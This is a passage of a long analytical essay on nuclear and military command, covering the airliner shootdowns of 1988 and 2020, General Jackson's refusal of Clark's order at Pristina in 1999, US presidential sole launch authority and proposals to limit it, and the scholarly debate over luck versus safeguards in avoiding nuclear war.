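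A look at a console would have exposed the error. The large screens could not show altitude, but the officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct figure on the display in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him. Normally their reports would have reached him through a second experienced officer, but for its Gulf deployment the ship had moved that officer's job to the adviser and left a novice at the old post. The novice pressed the wrong buttons several times while preparing the missiles. His mistakes hardly delayed the launch, because he got the sequence right three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key, and they gave nobody a reason to reconsider.

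Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked and Rogers had almost no time left. Rogers himself testified that it was one piece of information among many. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Crist's view seems stronger. Rogers had already held back once for lack of confirmation, and a report that the aircraft was climbing would have been a reason to hold back again. But the aircraft was still approaching and silent, so he might have fired anyway.

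The tapes show that the Aegis system tracked the aircraft correctly, but not that machines classify targets better than people. In 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The mistake then passed up the chain of command, as the first reports to headquarters confirmed the destruction of an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's first public account, of a plane diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's finding that the plane was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. If a leader had needed to decide on a further strike that morning, they would have relied on false information.

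### Ukraine International 752

Iranian air defences made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its forces expected a counter-attack, but civil flights continued. An Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's investigators traced the error to a launcher that its crew had not properly realigned after moving it. The system therefore showed aircraft in the wrong direction, and an airliner climbing away from Tehran looked like a threat approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to his superiors, but the message did not get through. He was supposed to wait for approval, but he fired without it because he thought he had only seconds to act.

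The safeguard was a call to a higher command that could have known about the departing flight. It depended on a working line and on an operator who would treat silence as a refusal. A coded lock prevents a nuclear weapon from being used without authorization, but the Iranian operator could fire without approval, and he believed that people might die if he waited. Iran's explanation fits the known facts, but it comes from the country whose forces shot down the airliner. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned to destroy an airliner, but they faulted Iran for leaving its airspace open and for not substantiating its account.

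### The choice that remained

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott class all three shootdowns as accidents and argue that accidents do not start nuclear wars by themselves. They are revising the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a state could frighten its rival only by creating a danger that nobody fully controlled, because no sane leader would carry out a threat of mutual destruction. Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. A climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

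Pauly and McDermott reply that somebody still has to decide what to do after a slip, and that this decision is itself dangerous. A leader in full control of the weapons may be unable to control anger, humiliation or a wish for revenge, and so may carry out a threat they would reject if they weighed the consequences. Their example is the American battleship Maine, which blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. Two presidents had tried to avoid war with Spain, but the loss so angered Congress that it chose to fight.

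The argument applies more to leaders than to the crews who fired. Osipovich's commanders and Rogers's crew misidentified the aircraft, and no evidence suggests that they wanted revenge. Their motive was closer to that of the generals of July 1914, who feared acting too late. The theory is also better at explaining why a leader might lash out than at predicting which leader will, since it allows for both war after the sinking of the Maine and restraint after these three disasters.

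None of the three shootdowns led to a wider war. President Reagan called the destruction of Flight 007 "an act of barbarism" but ordered no military response. After Flight 655, he sent Iran a note of deep regret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*. Iran, exhausted by its war with Iraq, did not go to open war with the United States. Flight 752 hardly tested anyone's restraint, because many of the dead were Iranians, and Ukraine and Canada had no realistic military option.

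The Korean case was the hardest of these tests because it set two nuclear powers against each other in a tense year. Even so, Reagan had days to choose his response, and the loss of an airliner neither weakened American forces nor gave him reason to expect another attack. If Osipovich had shot down a nuclear-armed bomber on alert, American commanders might have wondered whether a larger attack was starting, and they would have had much less time to find out.

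## Pristina airport, June 1999: a general refuses an order

The officers who shot down the three airliners thought they had almost no time to check with anyone. At Pristina airport in Kosovo in June 1999, a British general had two days to argue with his American commander about moving against Russian troops. When the commander insisted, the general refused and called London.

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia began on 24 March and ended 78 days later, according to RAND, an American research institute, after President Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's demands and Serb forces began to leave Kosovo. KFOR, a NATO-led peacekeeping force under Lieutenant General Michael Jackson, was waiting in Macedonia to replace them. Jackson reported to James Ellis, an American admiral in Naples, who reported to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

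### How the Russians got there first

Russia had helped persuade Milosevic to give in, and expected to police its own sector of Kosovo. NATO refused, fearing this would split the province between Serbs and Albanians. On 11 June about 200 Russian peacekeepers stationed in Bosnia painted "KFOR" on their vehicles and set off for Pristina.

It is unclear who in Moscow sent them. General Leonid Ivashov, who ran the defence ministry's department for international military cooperation, was closely involved. In *FEUILLETON 25 years of NATO bombing of Serbia (41)*, Bisenic concludes from Ivashov's own words that the General Staff either did not know of the move or opposed it. According to other accounts, the General Staff's head of operations ordered secret preparations in May. In the Spectator article *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, Fox (1999) doubted that the orders came from President Yeltsin.

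KFOR could have entered Kosovo a day earlier, Fox writes, but several contingents, particularly the American one, were not ready. The delay gave the Russians the opportunity to reach the airport first. Friction inside the alliance therefore helped cause the confrontation, although it later helped restrain it.

Clark wanted to keep the airfield out of Russian hands because large transport aircraft could land there and bring in reinforcements. Two hundred Russian soldiers without supplies could not hold much of Kosovo, but several battalions of paratroopers might have been able to take the sector NATO had refused to give Russia.

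### Friday 11 June: the plan to fly in

*Pristina* (Gareth, 2026) gives the fullest timetable of the three days, but it is a popular retelling that relies heavily on Jackson's memoir and gets some of the background wrong.

| Time on 11 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10.35 | Jackson and Ellis see the Russian column on CNN. Clark telephones and tells Jackson to secure the airport first |
| 11.45 | Intelligence expects the Russians at 15.00. Jackson and Ellis go to find the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, who is passing through Skopje airport. She calls the Russian foreign minister, who denies that anything unusual is happening |
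| About 13.00 | A Russian news agency reports that six transports have left Moscow with 1,000 airborne troops. Clark's written order to occupy the airfield arrives |
| Afternoon | Intelligence now expects the Russians at 18.00 and finds no sign of the transports. Paris withdraws its troops from the operation. The Americans offer six attack helicopters but no ground troops |
| Later | Clark announces that Yeltsin has promised President Clinton to withdraw the column, and puts the operation on hold |

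The plan was to fly British and French paratroopers to the airfield by helicopter. They would have entered Kosovo before the agreed time, and Jackson thought the Serbian army had survived the bombing almost intact. His only road to relieve them ran through the Kacanik defile, a gorge whose bridges and tunnels were ready for demolition. He later wrote that "one bolshy Serb engineer" could have closed it for days or weeks.

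A British airborne commander seems to have shared some of this worry. In Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, an opposition MP cites a leaked report by the commander of 5th Airborne Brigade, suggesting that KFOR would have had big problems if it had met serious Serb opposition. This is only modest support, because the MP was attacking the government and summarised the report in a sentence.

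Once the French had pulled out, Jackson decided to resign if Clark insisted on the landing. Yeltsin's reported promise spared him the choice.

### Saturday 12 June: helicopters, rain and closed airspace

KFOR crossed the border at 5 a.m. At about the same time, the Russian military attaché brought Jackson a letter announcing that Russian troops held the airport and intended to stay. British reconnaissance troops found them dug in around it.

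James Blunt, then a captain in the leading reconnaissance troop and later a famous singer, recalled that an order from Clark came over the radio to "overpower" the Russians, with unusual words such as "destroy". In Gareth's retelling, Blunt and his fellow officers twice asked for confirmation and agreed to refuse if the answer stayed the same, at the risk of a court martial. Jackson then cut in and told them to surround the airfield instead.

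This story needs more caution than the generals' accounts. Blunt told it publicly about eleven years later. A supreme commander would not normally radio orders to a captain several levels below him, so Blunt may have heard someone relay Clark's instructions. Clark and Jackson describe orders to occupy the airfield or block the runway. His account is good evidence that the Russians were pointing weapons at his men, but not a reliable record of the exact words of an order from Clark.

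That evening Jackson flew to the airport, where he shared a flask of whisky with the Russian commander, General Viktor Zavarzin. Meanwhile Clark called Jackson's chief of staff, Andrew Ridgway, and told him to block the runway with helicopters. The commander of KFOR's American contingent first declined to supply them, saying the operation fell outside the force's UN mandate. He later changed his mind, but by then the weather was too bad to fly.

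Newsweek, quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (1999), gives a different version, in which Clark asked Ellis for the helicopters and Ellis balked because Jackson would not like it. Fox writes that Ellis referred the request to Washington, and places this a day earlier. Clark may have tried more than one route. If Gareth's version is right, this attempt failed because of the rain, and Jackson was away and could not have stopped it.

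Airspace closures were a separate brake on escalation. The US State Department had asked Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria to close their airspace to Russian military flights, and all three agreed. According to Gareth, Russia told Romania that a transport would enter its airspace with or without permission. The Romanian defence minister replied that he would have to send up a fighter, whose pilot might shoot the transport down by mistake. No more flights tried to get through. The closure is well established, but the minister's reply sounds polished by retelling.

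The airspace closure made delay safer, because the Russians at the airport could not receive reinforcements while the generals argued. But it was also dangerous, because if Moscow had tested the Romanian threat, a pilot would have had to decide whether to shoot down a plane, as Osipovich did over Sakhalin, this time with Russian soldiers aboard.

### Sunday 13 June: the refusal

Clark flew to Jackson's headquarters, an old shoe factory outside Skopje. Jackson's staff told him that the Russians were surrounded, short of supplies and cut off by air. Clark still wanted the runway blocked. In *Retired General Wesley Clark's "Waging Modern War"*, a PBS interview about his memoir, Clark said Jackson refused at about 8.30 in the morning.

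*When thieves fall out*, a column by Elkins that is hostile to NATO, quotes the exchange from that memoir. Jackson told Clark that he had no authority to give the order. Clark answered that he did, and that NATO's secretary-general supported him. Jackson said, "Sir, I'm not starting World War Three for you." Clark replied that he was not asking for a war, and that blocking the runways would spare them "an issue that could produce a crisis".

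Fox places Jackson's remark on 11 June, but both generals, who were in the room, place it on the 13th. The obituary *Michael Jackson, British General Who Disobeyed U.S. Superior, Dies at 80* (2024) gives a milder American version of the wording, in which Jackson said only that the airport was not worth a world war. Clark had little reason to exaggerate a rebuke of himself, so the version in his memoir is probably close to what Jackson said.

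Jackson telephoned General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, and told him he would resign rather than order an attack. Guthrie asked to speak to Clark and told him that both he and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with Jackson. This surprised Clark, who believed that Washington had suggested blocking the runways. He rang Shelton at about three in the morning, Washington time.

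According to Clark, Shelton told him, "we don't want a confrontation but I do support you." Shelton later testified to Congress that he and Guthrie had resolved the dispute in Jackson's favour. The two statements are compatible if Shelton liked the idea of blocking the runway but would not risk a fight to do it. Jackson, who had met the Russian commander the night before, was telling everyone that a fight was likely.

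In Gareth's account, Clark then made the order formal and told Jackson to obey it or resign. Jackson gave way, but argued that helicopters could not block the runway properly, and the two men settled on armoured vehicles. The British 4th Armoured Brigade was the only armoured unit in Kosovo that could do this. General Richard Dannatt, who commanded the British contingent, rang the Ministry of Defence in London, which refused to let the brigade block the runway. Guthrie then called Shelton, and Shelton told Clark to stop.

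If this is right, Jackson's refusal only delayed the order, which the British government then stopped. Jackson insisted in his memoir that he had not known Dannatt would call London. Clark, understandably, did not believe him. If Jackson had resigned, Clark might have sent American helicopters. By staying, Jackson kept the task with British troops, whom London could withhold.

### Why a NATO general could say no

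Governments lend troops to NATO without giving up final command of them. Fox explains that a general in Jackson's position receives "operational control", which lets him direct national contingents only in a mission that their governments have approved. If an order goes beyond what was agreed or harms a country's interests, that country's government or contingent commander can refuse to take part, which officers call playing a red card.

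KFOR's approved mission was to enter Kosovo under an agreement with the Serbs, and it did not include moving against Russian soldiers. Clark's deputy, General Rupert Smith, had pointed this out to Jackson on the Friday, shortly before the French withdrew. The national commanders only had to ask their governments, and did not need to prove that the order was illegal, which is a separate ground for refusal.

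Dannatt's refusal fits this arrangement exactly. Jackson's position was less secure because he was acting as a NATO commander under Clark, not as head of the British contingent. Fox tries to resolve this difficulty by writing that Jackson "did not exactly refuse" and only reported that governments were playing their red cards. That may be true of Friday, but both generals recall an open refusal on Sunday.

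The dispute angered some people in Washington. At a Senate hearing that September, Shelton called Jackson's actions "troubling", although he had helped to settle the matter in Jackson's favour. The committee's chairman, Senator John Warner, complained that an army could not work if officers at every level second-guessed their orders. This is a serious objection, because a veto can block a necessary order as easily as a reckless one. But Fox found that the Americans had used more vetoes, or "red cards", in Kosovo than anybody else. Governments would probably lend fewer troops to an alliance that ignored their vetoes.

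Clark told PBS that Britain had set the policy because it had supplied most of the ground troops. An American veto would have counted for more if the soldiers at risk had been American. The strength of this brake therefore depends on whose troops a commander needs. It would have been much weaker if Clark had had his own brigade nearby.

### What blocking the runway might have led to

Clark's case was stronger than popular accounts suggest. He wanted to put vehicles on the runway, and the Russians there were few, isolated and possibly without clear backing from Moscow. Several Russian battalions would have been much harder to deal with, so acting early might have avoided a worse confrontation. British troops had already worked their way onto the southern end of the runway on Saturday evening without a shot being fired, which suggests that the Russians would tolerate some pressure.

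However, small advances under local commanders differed from an order to take the whole runway. Jackson was sure that Zavarzin's men would fight if pressed. Serbian militiamen had joined them, according to Gareth. Adrian Freer, a British paratroop commander who was there, told Prishtina Insight 25 years later that the situation had been "extremely tense". It was also dangerous that no one was sure who was in charge in Moscow, because finding someone who could order a ceasefire might have taken hours.

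The balance of risk changed over the weekend. On Friday NATO might still have arrived first and left the Russians to decide whether to attack, though the paratroopers might have had to fight the Serbs. By Sunday the Russians held the airfield, so NATO would have had to make the first move, and the closed airspace had removed most of the reason to do so. Jackson's judgement on Sunday looks right even without hindsight.

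The Knowledge's *The grizzled British general who prevented World War Three* relays a claim by John Rathbone of the Financial Times that the world came closer to nuclear war at Pristina than at any other time since the Cold War. Before such a war could start, somebody would have had to open fire, local commanders would have had to keep fighting, and Moscow would have had to retaliate elsewhere, since it could not get more troops to Kosovo. NATO would then have had to strike back at Russia. Governments would have had hours or days to think at each stage, and neither side had reason to fear that its nuclear forces were about to be destroyed.

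Fighting did break out elsewhere in Kosovo that Sunday. German KFOR troops in the town of Prizren killed two armed Serbs in a firefight, and the Serb withdrawal continued. Killing Russian soldiers would have been more serious, because Russia was a nuclear power and its leaders already felt humiliated by the bombing. The most likely consequence was still political. Russia might have turned against the settlement it had helped to arrange, and the war in Kosovo might have started again. Russia later accepted an agreement under which its peacekeepers served across Kosovo without a sector of their own, so NATO lost little by waiting.

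### A general with a telephone

Jackson could call the head of the British armed forces and have an answer within minutes. Clark then had to deal with the British government, not just Jackson. Jackson later led the British Army, according to his Forces News obituary, whereas Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his logbook.

Blunt and his fellow officers had no such protection. They could query the order, claim that the radio was garbled and wait, but after that they could only refuse openly and probably face a court martial. Their superiors could have replaced them within the hour. Stalling still helped because it gave Jackson time to intervene.

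The need for a superior's support also limits what a refusal can do. Jackson's refusal worked because Guthrie agreed with him. If London had sided with Clark, Jackson would have had to obey or resign, and Clark could have given the same order to his replacement.

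## Who can refuse a leader's order to launch, 1973 to 2026

General Jackson could telephone London and find a government willing to support his refusal, but an American officer who doubts a president's order to launch nuclear weapons has no higher authority to call. Major Harold Hering raised this problem in 1973, while he was training to launch Minuteman missiles. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* reports that he approached his instructor after class and asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some check would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

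Hering had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and expected promotion to lieutenant colonel. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force took him off the course, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He told a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed a way to recognise them. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He became a long-distance lorry driver and later a counsellor, and told Slate that he would ask the question again.

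### What the president needs from other people

Under the American rule of sole authority, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this rule largely to policy tradition, backed by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The National Security Council wrote it down in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

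The president's sole authority over nuclear use began partly as a restraint on the military. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved a directive for the atomic bombing of Japan that allowed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman took control of nuclear use that August. Knight-Boyle thinks Truman did so largely because others had left him out of the planning. Sole authority keeps generals from starting a nuclear war, but it also leaves them with no formal power to stop a president from starting one.

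The procedure has six steps.

1. If sensors report an attack, officers bring the president into an emergency conference. A president who wants to strike first contacts a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon.
2. Advisers explain the situation and the options. The president may ignore them or not ask for their views at all.
3. The president picks a plan from the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase, or asks Strategic Command to prepare a new one.
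4. The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity and does not unlock any weapon.
5. The command centre turns the order into a coded message and sends it, which can take as little as a minute.
6. Crews authenticate the message and launch. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

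The American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The Congressional Research Service writes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The officer who checks the code confirms who gave the order but has no formal role in judging whether it is wise.

Advisers can still delay a launch by arguing, and officers at the command centre can delay it by asking questions before they send the message. The launch crews are in the worst position to object. Knight-Boyle points out that they would not know why the president had given the order or even whether an attack was under way, and any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles.

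If missiles seem to be on their way, the president has less than ten minutes to decide, and anyone who wants to object has only part of that time. If the president calls unexpectedly to order a first strike, there is no deadline. General Robert Kehler, who headed Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that the command centre would then probably question the president and call in senior officials. He would first have asked his own staff why the president was waking him to discuss nuclear weapons. He would not have refused at that point, but would have said he needed more information.

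This makes an unprovoked peacetime launch hard to carry out. A crisis is more dangerous, because there is already a reason to discuss nuclear weapons and the president's order would surprise nobody. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle he was not very worried about a president who simply went mad, but said there was little protection against one who was "erratic in a war".

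### Schlesinger's instruction of 1974

The best-known attempt to put someone between a president and the weapons came the year after Hering's question. As the story is usually told, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger feared that President Nixon, who was drinking heavily as the Watergate scandal worsened, might give a dangerous order, so he told the military to check any unusual White House order with him first. In Knight-Boyle's version, they could also check with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state.

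The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* accepts the story, relying on the reporter Seymour Hersh. In Hersh's account, Schlesinger spoke indirectly to General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about following only White House orders that Schlesinger had approved. An unnamed member of the Joint Chiefs remembered Brown telling his colleagues he had just had "the strangest conversation with the Secretary of Defense".

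History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* calls the story a myth that originated with Schlesinger. It finds no document that confirms the story and no public official who supported it. Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said no officer could have acted outside the chain of command anyway.

Brown told President Ford, Nixon's successor, that there had been no alert and no recorded message from Schlesinger's office. The denial is narrow because a private conversation would leave no recorded message. The story reached the newspapers within weeks of Nixon's resignation in August 1974, so Schlesinger did not invent it in old age. A front-page New York Times report, quoted in Time, described a worry that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly. Those units could have been troops near Washington as easily as nuclear forces. The Pentagon's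 OSD Historical Office credits Schlesinger with making sure that Nixon gave the military no improper orders.

Schlesinger probably said something to Brown, but there is no good evidence that he issued a formal instruction or that nuclear weapons were his main concern. Nixon never gave the order that Schlesinger feared. If he had, an officer at the command centre would have had to choose between the president's legal authority and a private request from the defence secretary that the officer had no duty to follow.

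### Milley's calls and Kehler's testimony

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in President Trump's first term, took similar precautions. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, he told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if they received a launch order from the president. He also called his Chinese counterpart in 2020 and early 2021 to say the United States was not planning an attack. In September 2021 he defended the calls and his review of launch procedures before a House committee.

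In a memorandum to Congress, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Milley described himself as part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not of the "chain of command". His role in the formal conference would have been to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". By that account, he was protecting his place in the conference, which is easier to defend than Schlesinger's reported claim to approve orders himself, but was a weaker safeguard because the president could have refused to listen to him. The calls to Beijing may have done more to prevent escalation. If Chinese commanders feared an attack, they might have raised their readiness, as Soviet air commanders did during Able Archer.

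Kehler gave the fullest public account of a possible refusal on 14 November 2017, at a Senate hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Neither house's foreign relations committee had held a hearing on the subject since 1976. Kehler testified that the American military "does not blindly follow orders" and that a nuclear order must be legal. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether Strategic Command could therefore refuse an illegal order from the president. Kehler said it could, but that this would lead to a "very difficult conversation", The Durango Herald reported.

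He was much less sure what would happen next. The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky* (2017) quotes him as saying he would have told the president, "I'm not ready to proceed." Asked what would follow, he answered, "I don't know exactly" (The Globe Post, 2017). Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who testified beside him, said the president could replace the commander or even the defence secretary, but that this would cause "a real constitutional crisis".

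General John Hyten, a later head of Strategic Command, put more weight on obedience. He told senators at a confirmation hearing that his job would be to give advice and that the authority to launch belonged to the president. The two generals' positions are compatible, since an officer can advise, object and still comply. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

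The president's power to replace people weakens any refusal. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each officer in line for the post has a 60 per cent chance of refusing a wrongful order, independently of the others. A president who gives up after one refusal is stopped 60 per cent of the time, but one who is prepared to dismiss two officers and ask a third is stopped only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), because all three must refuse. The real chance of three refusals could be higher than this calculation suggests, because an officer who knows why his predecessor was dismissed has strong reason to suspect that something is wrong. Each dismissal also takes time, during which the president may reconsider or other politicians may intervene.

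### When a terrible order is lawful

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Anyone who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can be confined for up to five years in peacetime and sentenced to death in war. Feaver told the 2017 hearing that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command from someone entitled to give it. An officer who is unsure whether an order is lawful therefore has good reason to obey it.

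A nuclear strike has to pass the same three tests as any other attack. It must be necessary for a military purpose (necessity), it must be aimed at military targets and not at civilians (distinction), and the harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). Lawyers apply these tests as planners prepare the options in the black book, often years before anyone might use them.

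This review makes refusal less likely. An officer ordered to carry out a listed plan knows that lawyers have already approved its targets and weapons. Those lawyers could not have judged whether the circumstances on the day would justify using it, but an officer with a few minutes to decide may find it hard to separate the two questions. A plan devised during a crisis gets a new but faster review by lawyers at Strategic Command, the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff. Planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds. The largest attacks would therefore have to use listed plans, and might get less legal scrutiny on the day than small improvised ones.

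Proportionality can also permit enormous destruction. Weaver gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. He considered this proportionate, provided that planners could show the lawyers that the strike would save those Americans. In a war between nuclear powers, such estimates would depend on guesses about what the enemy would do, and the president might have the strongest views on that.

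None of the three tests concerns the president's state of mind. A president could order a lawful strike out of rage or for foolish reasons, and an officer who refused because the president seemed unbalanced would have no clear legal defence. The law also helps little in a false alarm, because if the president and the officers all believe that missiles are coming, an order to retaliate will probably look lawful to them. Doubt about the warning, which was Petrov's reason in 1983, is a better ground for delay in that case.

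### Russia and France

In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff all have access to the nuclear codes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) finds it unclear whether all three must take part, but describes the system as designed to keep one person from issuing a launch command alone. Some experts think more people would have to be involved if Russia used nuclear weapons first.

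If Russia does require all three, a minister with doubts could stop a launch by doing nothing, while an American officer has to resist an order openly. This advantage may be small in practice, because the president chooses the other two men and might not keep anyone who seemed likely to hold back.

France is closer to the American model. The president alone can order a launch, although the Union of Concerned Scientists says that the chief of the president's military staff and the chief of the defence staff may also be involved.

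### Proposals for a second consent

In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61 per cent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. According to the Arms Control Association, most proposals to change it deal with first use and would leave the president free to act alone once the country is under nuclear attack.

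| Proposal | What it would require | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, reintroduced January 2025 | Approval by Congress | A nuclear first strike |
| Representative Scott Peters, May 2025 | The defence secretary certifies to Congress that the order is valid and legal | A nuclear first strike |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal; either may delegate | Any launch except "under conditions of enemy attack" |
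| Representative Elissa Slotkin, September 2022 | The defence secretary notifies Congress first | Nuclear use without a declaration of war |

Slotkin's bill, listed in ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022), would have forced a pause that members of Congress could have used to protest, but it would not have given anyone a veto.

The usual objection to requiring a second person's consent is that it would slow the response to an attack and so weaken deterrence. At the 2017 hearing, Kehler warned that changes or conflicting signals could have "profound implications" for deterrence and for the confidence of the nuclear forces. The objection is persuasive when an attack is already under way, but much less so for a first strike, because the president chooses when to launch and can usually wait for consent. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that in the vast majority of scenarios there would be time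 to involve several decision-makers.

The legal objections are harder to answer. Mulligan explains in *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons?* that the boundary between the war powers of Congress and the president has been disputed since the country's founding, and that courts have tended to avoid ruling on it. Knight-Boyle adds that a veto for unelected officials would be constitutionally and democratically questionable, and doubts that officials appointed by the president would provide much of a check. A president could dismiss a reluctant defence secretary as well as a reluctant general.

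Certification would still improve on the present arrangement because it would simplify an officer's decision. Betts and Waxman object to relying on "military disobedience without clear legal backing", which they consider unreliable and bad for the constitution. At present, an officer who blocks an order must judge its legality alone and risks prison if he is wrong. Under their scheme, he would only have to notice that a signature was missing, and he would be obeying the law by holding back the message.

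These proposals would do little about false alarms. A warning of 200 incoming missiles, like the one on Strategic Air Command's screens in June 1980, might count as "conditions of enemy attack". The president could then act alone when the chance of a mistake was greatest. If it was unclear whether the warning counted, officials would have to decide while missiles might already be in flight.

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the arms-control analyst Tom Collina would address this problem by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. Weaver objected to taking missiles off alert, telling Knight-Boyle that Minuteman's guidance system was built to run continuously and often fails to restart after maintenance. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever country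 finished first would be tempted to strike.

Such a race would resemble the mobilisations of July 1914, so the second objection is serious. But either country could wait and still retaliate from submarines at sea. Weaver himself thinks that launching on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack. Once bombers are on alert and more submarines have put to sea, losing the land-based missiles would matter less, so a president would have less need to decide before the warning can be checked.

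Knight-Boyle expects that legislation to make any of these changes would fail even in favourable political conditions, and that a new administration could easily reverse any procedure its predecessor adopted. She also asks how far the existing safeguards depend on officials respecting norms, citing President Trump's disputed deployments of troops in American cities in 2025. As far as she knew, none of his actions had directly affected the launch system.

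## Luck or safeguards: the argument since 1993

Scholars disagree about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some credit launch safeguards, while others think the world has been lucky. Knight-Boyle's question about how far those safeguards depend on officials respecting norms is part of this longer argument.

### Sagan and the defenders of the system

The argument took its present form with Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan interviewed officers, requested military records under the Freedom of Information Act, and tested two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, accidents become extremely rare if leaders put safety first, back up each safeguard with another and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory predicts that small faults in a complicated, fast-moving system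 will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory better explained the nuclear record, even though decades without an accidental nuclear war seem to favour high reliability theory.

He argued in part that an extra safeguard can introduce a new fault. The chip failure of June 1980 is a good example, because the chip corrupted messages that NORAD sent only to test its lines.

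According to Kalanyos's *What Luck Has to Do With It* (2025), Sagan counted luck among the reasons the Cuban crisis ended without a nuclear exchange, but did not want to overstate its role because so many other factors had shaped the outcome.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in a published debate with Sagan in 1995 that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero, according to *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018). Defense Priorities, an American think tank, similarly argues that nuclear war is always possible but that the terror it inspires makes it highly unlikely. That fear is a good reason to expect leaders to avoid starting a nuclear war, but it is less reassuring about false alarms, because a leader who believes missiles are already on their way may think there is nothing left to deter.

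Other statements that seem to conflict are about different dangers. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan quotes a former US Air Force chief of staff who put the chance of a missile launch without the president's authorisation "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Rowan contrasts this with the views of two former defence secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, who both stressed the role of luck. All three could be right, because a president could still order a launch by mistake.

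The facts of an accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, can support either side. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed, according to the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). Arms Control Wonk points out that deterrence and diplomacy cannot explain why such accidents caused no nuclear explosion. A defender of the system would say that the designers fitted six devices so that one would hold. But if each device had a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, exactly five would fail in about one in 18,500 such accidents. It is much more likely that the crash itself caused several devices to fail at once. This would be a common-cause failure, which supports Sagan's argument.

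### Thirteen incidents or none

In 2014 the debate shifted from organisations to individuals. In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) listed thirteen incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, including Petrov's alarm. They concluded that the world had been lucky and that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", had several times prevented nuclear use. They also asked how long such good judgement could last and whether officers in every nuclear state would show it.

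The list is more varied than this conclusion suggests. It gives conflict escalation as the only cause of four of the thirteen incidents: the readiness of British nuclear forces in October 1962, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, and the India–Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–02. The main question in cases like these is what political leaders would have risked, rather than whether a duty officer would break a rule. Disobedience is also rarer in the best-known cases than Lewis and colleagues imply. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, so he was doing it when he judged one false. If Arkhipov talked Savitsky out of using the torpedo, he was upholding the written rule.

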